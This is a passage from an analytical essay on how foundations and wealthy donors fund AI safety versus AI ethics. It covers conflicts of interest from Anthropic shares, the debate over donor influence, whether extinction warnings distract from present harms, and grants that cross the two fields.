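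Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. According to the New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Moskovitz says they invested "to promote safety, not racing" and wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Giving up the profit removes one motive for going easy on Anthropic. But their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell whether it still holds the shares or whom it will fund. If it does, its budget still depends on Anthropic's value.

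Tallinn has defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest would have changed little. His investments also pay most when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his giving is most needed. He concedes that the criticism has force when one considers what would happen if everyone who shared his worries did the same. He also admits that shares he can't sell may be useless if the danger comes soon. By 2023 he thought he had failed to gain the influence he wanted from investing, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

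Tallinn's first argument is convincing about money but less so about reputation. A well-known critic of reckless AI development who invests in a company may help it recruit people who share his fears, and Tallinn accepts that this is plausible. The grants are some evidence that the investments have not silenced him. In 2025 SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. It is harder to know which critics never applied because they expected a refusal.

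The listing could make the problem much larger. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard thinks Coefficient is well placed to direct some of this money. Berger expects donors to defer to organisations like his on well under half of the new AI wealth, and says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Rockefeller faces a similar conflict through its partnership with the OpenAI Foundation.

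These new donors may be less willing than Moskovitz to call for a slowdown, since many will still work at Anthropic and own its shares. They could be more comfortable funding technical research, which the company can use, than campaigns for laws that would restrict it. Coefficient could reduce this risk by letting them give to a common fund without a say over individual grants, and by publishing how much goes to work that Anthropic opposes.

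### Should private donors have this much influence?

Reich, who has debated private giving with Berger for about 15 years, thinks a democracy should examine the power of big philanthropy like any other power, even when the donor has no shares in AI. He defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". His example is Bill Gates, who saw a documentary he liked about a school curriculum while exercising and wanted to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich has ideas about schools too, but he can't pay to have them tested.

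Berger thinks that a large gift, like a small one, expresses a person's view of how to make the world better, and that Reich's demand for public justification leaves donors too little freedom to act on their own views. He adds that voters and markets neglect some people. For example, someone who needs a malaria vaccine in a poor country can't vote in American elections and has too little money to influence drug companies. The same reasoning applies to foreigners and future generations whom an American AI company might endanger.

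Reich replies that freedom to give does not entitle anyone to a public subsidy. In the United States, donors of shares can deduct the full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain, as UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains. Berger largely agrees that this is unfair. He says the tax rules for donated shares favour the rich, while many ordinary donors get no subsidy. Congress could therefore cut the subsidy without accepting Reich's wider theory or undermining Berger's defence of private giving.

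The two also agree that donors can usefully pay for long experiments that governments and companies avoid. Reich wants donors to test ideas and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work. Rockefeller's city pilots fit this model fairly well, but an AI catastrophe doesn't, because nobody can run a trial of one and show voters the result. The essay *Defending philanthropy against democracy* rejects the demand that philanthropy be specially justified. It argues that private giving is usually legitimate as a procedure, whether or not it does more good than public spending.

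Asterisk, which hosted the debate, receives money from Coefficient, but Reich was free to criticise Coefficient and did. He also recommended it to new donors because it can give their money away quickly and well without each of them hiring a large staff. He worries most when philanthropists try to change public policy, so his concern applies more to Coefficient's grants for governance than to those for technical research. A law that a legislature passes after open debate could meet his standard even if a donor paid for the research behind it. Private advice to officials from experts paid by a donor would be less likely to meet it.

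## Do these funders keep AI ethics and AI safety apart?

Some critics of safety funders go further than Reich, saying that rich donors have drawn researchers and politicians away from the harm AI does now and towards speculative disasters. Rockefeller mostly doesn't fund the critics' side of this debate, though its concern for poorer people alive today might suggest that it would.

### Who pays for AI ethics?

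The Rockefeller Foundation mainly helps people use AI, whereas researchers in AI ethics often ask whether anyone should use a given system and who gets to decide. For example, a group that wanted a city to scrap a biased benefits algorithm would be a poor fit for Cities Deliver, its funding call with the OpenAI Foundation.

Much of the money for such critics comes from other foundations, especially Ford and MacArthur. In October 2025 these two and eight others launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promises $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the other members are the Doris Duke, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Rockefeller was not among them. When Humanity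 AI (2026) announced a call for grants in September, it listed the same ten founders and no later members. Its only visible Rockefeller connection is Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a separate non-profit that hosts the coalition and manages its pooled fund.

The coalition's first pooled grants went partly to well-known critics of the AI industry. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies how to hold companies and governments accountable for AI, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The MacArthur Foundation is giving AI Now a further $2 million for work on national security, according to its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

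The contrast with Rockefeller is clearest in Humanity AI's $10 million call for community projects. Humanity AI's executive director, Beth Goldberg, wants projects that show what a better future looks like, "with AI or without it". Groups can apply for money to challenge an AI system as well as to build one. If they use AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open ones, which anyone can download and run. Rockefeller's partner in Cities Deliver, by contrast, controls a company that sells access to closed models.

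Comparing three groups of funders therefore makes more sense than comparing two. Rockefeller funds the use of AI, Humanity AI funds scrutiny and public control of it, and Coefficient and SFF fund work to prevent catastrophes. The groups overlap. MacArthur is also starting a programme to widen who creates, uses and benefits from AI, which sounds much like Rockefeller's work, and the state officials whom Rockefeller supports are working on ways to check systems for bias. Rockefeller may also have made individual grants to critics of AI. Still, Ford and MacArthur are the first funders to look at when judging how well funded AI ethics is.

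### The argument about distraction

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, two of the best-known critics of safety funders, argue that wealthy donors steer research and policy towards speculative dangers. In *Wired*, Gebru argued against effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has shaped much of AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the general argument. Talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes towards preventing an unlikely catastrophe is unavailable to people whom AI is already hurting, many of them from marginalised groups. On this view, those people are asked to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the hypothetical risk.

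Some critics add that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and attracts investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this argument to poorer countries, which that investment may harm. It also describes the usual list of immediate harms as inadequate for the global South, where misinformation campaigns were a problem before chatbots existed, as in Kenya. On that view, American ethics funders could be overlooking the same people as safety funders.

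Safety researchers reply that existential risks from AI are real, that few others fund work to reduce them, and that nobody has to choose between addressing them and addressing AI's present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its author, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how harms from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where voters no longer trust any video or news report may cope badly with a pandemic.

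*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The warnings may not have caused the investment boom; a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the boom and the boom caused the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms, and AI companies show strong concern about harms that could damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

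Much of this dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is anywhere near what many safety researchers believe, moving some money from work on bias to work on preventing catastrophe would be defensible. If it is close to zero, the safety grants are a waste even if they take nothing from other work. Evidence about distraction can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but it can show whether safety funding has the side effects critics fear.

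### How separate are the researchers?

The best evidence of a divide is Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Their author network included only people with at least two papers in the set.

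A study of co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Its figures imply that the share would be about half if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

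But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, matched both sets of keywords and counted as mixed. The paper's percentages are exactly consistent if the 83.1 per cent covers only ties among safety and ethics authors, which suggests that it leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to one field. Counting as mixed takes little work in the other field, since a safety researcher with one paper on fairness would qualify. Even so, many people in these fields have done at least some work on the other's subject, which the 83.1 per cent figure doesn't show.

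Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever they work on.

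None of this shows that funding contributes to the divide. The paper lists separate funding streams among the things that sustain it, along with separate conferences and university departments, but it doesn't measure grants. A sociologist and a machine learning engineer might rarely write together even if the same donor funded both. One could test the effect of funding by comparing researchers who narrowly won a safety grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether the winners were more likely to stop working with colleagues in ethics. Coefficient has the application records needed for this.

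### Do warnings about extinction change what people worry about?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated outcomes of AI on measures such as how likely they were or how much they would matter.

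In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. The effect on belief in immediate harm was smaller in the third experiment and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

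One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Across the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

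These experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They don't test years of exposure, and they provide little evidence about donors. Participants who rate each risk on its own scale can worry more about one without worrying less about another, but a foundation with $10 million to spend has less left for other risks when it gives more to one.

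People on both sides could easily overread the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to AI safety, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, taking the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but noting that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

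### Has safety money cost AI ethics anything?

Grant records don't suggest that ethics groups lost money, as some feared they would, when human extinction from AI became a popular topic in spring 2023. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* describes a joint effort with other donors that also paid for research on discrimination and bias. Two grantees are a small sample, though, and Ford might have given even more without the extinction debate.

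If Moskovitz and Tuna had never heard of AI safety, DAIR would probably have no more money than it does now. Their main alternatives are causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare, as their $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations suggests. The money that AI ethics could lose to AI safety is that of donors who care about AI in general and haven't decided which problem to work on, and nobody seems to have measured how they choose.

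Safety funding could more plausibly weaken AI ethics by drawing people away from it. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of Coefficient's expected AI giving in 2026, and covers schools and the arts as well as accountability. A graduate student interested in both fields will see far more jobs and fellowships in safety. Talent could shift this way even if no donor moves money out of ethics, and the effect should grow as the funding gap widens.

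Evidence about policy is mixed. Safety funding may have set the agenda of a summit without crowding other harms out of the law. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", although she had warned that same month that hypothetical risks were pulling resources and legislators' attention away from existing harms.

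### Two responses to lost jobs in poorer countries

Rockefeller and Coefficient both took up the problem of AI-driven job losses in poorer countries in 2026, and they describe it in similar terms. Call centres and basic software work have given many people in countries like India a way into the middle class, and AI can now do much of that work. Factories that rely on cheap labour may also lose their advantage as automation improves.

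The Institute for Human Flourishing launched in September with backing from Rockefeller, Schmidt Philanthropies and the Indian government. Urvashi Aneja leads the institute, which is based in India. Its founder, Ravi Venkatesan, used to run Microsoft India and has served on Rockefeller's board, according to Information Matters' *India's AI Moment* (2026). The institute thinks the larger danger is a missed opportunity. Nearly 90 per cent of India's workers are in informal jobs, and AI could help farmers, artisans and tiny businesses, but investors prefer large firms. Its Livelihoods Lab will test AI with workers in real organisations. The Rockefeller Foundation says the lab will publish every finding regardless of outcome, which is a better commitment than Cali's dengue project made.

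Coefficient's call, which opened in June, puts more weight on what governments should do if the jobs disappear. Wage taxes would then bring in less just as more people needed help. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* suggests studying how countries with weak tax offices could raise money in other ways, and setting up a small team inside a government to redesign cash payments for people who lose work. Other ideas concern medicine. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery, poorer countries may need more capacity to run trials and approve treatments.

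The two efforts overlap most in measurement. The institute plans an observatory to track how AI affects workers, and Coefficient Giving's call suggested a quarterly survey of income, hours and employment in outsourcing and similar work. The call was open to think tanks anywhere and favoured new organisations that know poorer countries well, so the institute's observatory would have been a natural candidate. The Livelihoods Lab would have been a poor fit because the call excluded AI tools, though Coefficient Giving funds some AI tools through its regular grants.

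They could also correct each other's mistakes. If AI replaces outsourcing workers within a few years, teaching artisans to use AI will not make up for the lost wages or taxes. If change is slower, a government that prepared for mass unemployment may have neglected cheap ways to make its farmers richer. One good survey would help both funders find out which is happening.

The call is only partial evidence that Coefficient combines AI ethics and AI safety. It excludes catastrophic risks, which the Navigating Transformative AI fund covers, and its $10–30 million is at most about 3 per cent of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI that year. Its subject is also closer to development economics than to AI ethics. Someone studying discrimination by hiring software in Nairobi could perhaps apply under the heading of regulation, since one suggested grant would help officials oversee automated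 hiring. But they would have to show a measurable effect on health or income.

### Grants that cross the divide

SFF's Fairness track is closer to AI ethics. It is for projects that give the "global majority" more influence over AI, resist monopolies and prevent discriminatory abuses of power. The Fairness group allocated about 5 per cent of the 2025 round, and SFF planned to give the track $2–4 million in 2026. Tallinn sets the recommenders' weights, so the small share was probably partly his choice. Other groups may also have funded ethics projects.

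Funding also goes in the other direction. Packard, a founder of Humanity AI, gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries to work on reducing risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so Packard evidently sees no conflict between a programme on rights and a meeting about AI safety. The grants are small, but the second one suggests a continuing interest.

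Omidyar Network, another Humanity AI founder, and the Future of Life Institute both sit on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". Groups that disagree about which danger is worse can still agree that a few companies have too much power, and policy campaigns may bring them together more easily than research does.

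Rockefeller and the safety funders don't appear to share any major AI grantee. They may overlap in smaller grants, especially at large universities, where different departments take money from many donors. The lack of a shared major grantee is weak evidence that funders keep ethics and safety apart, because a farming app and an alignment laboratory are unlikely to apply for the same grant. An organisation with large grants from both Ford and Coefficient would be more informative.

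Funders could bring AI ethics and AI safety researchers together by paying for projects that need both. Roytburg and Miller suggest auditing systems for bias with interpretability, a set of AI safety methods for working out what happens inside a model. They also propose a test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. Either Coefficient or Humanity AI could offer a few million dollars for such work and require each team to include people from both fields, without first agreeing on which danger matters more.
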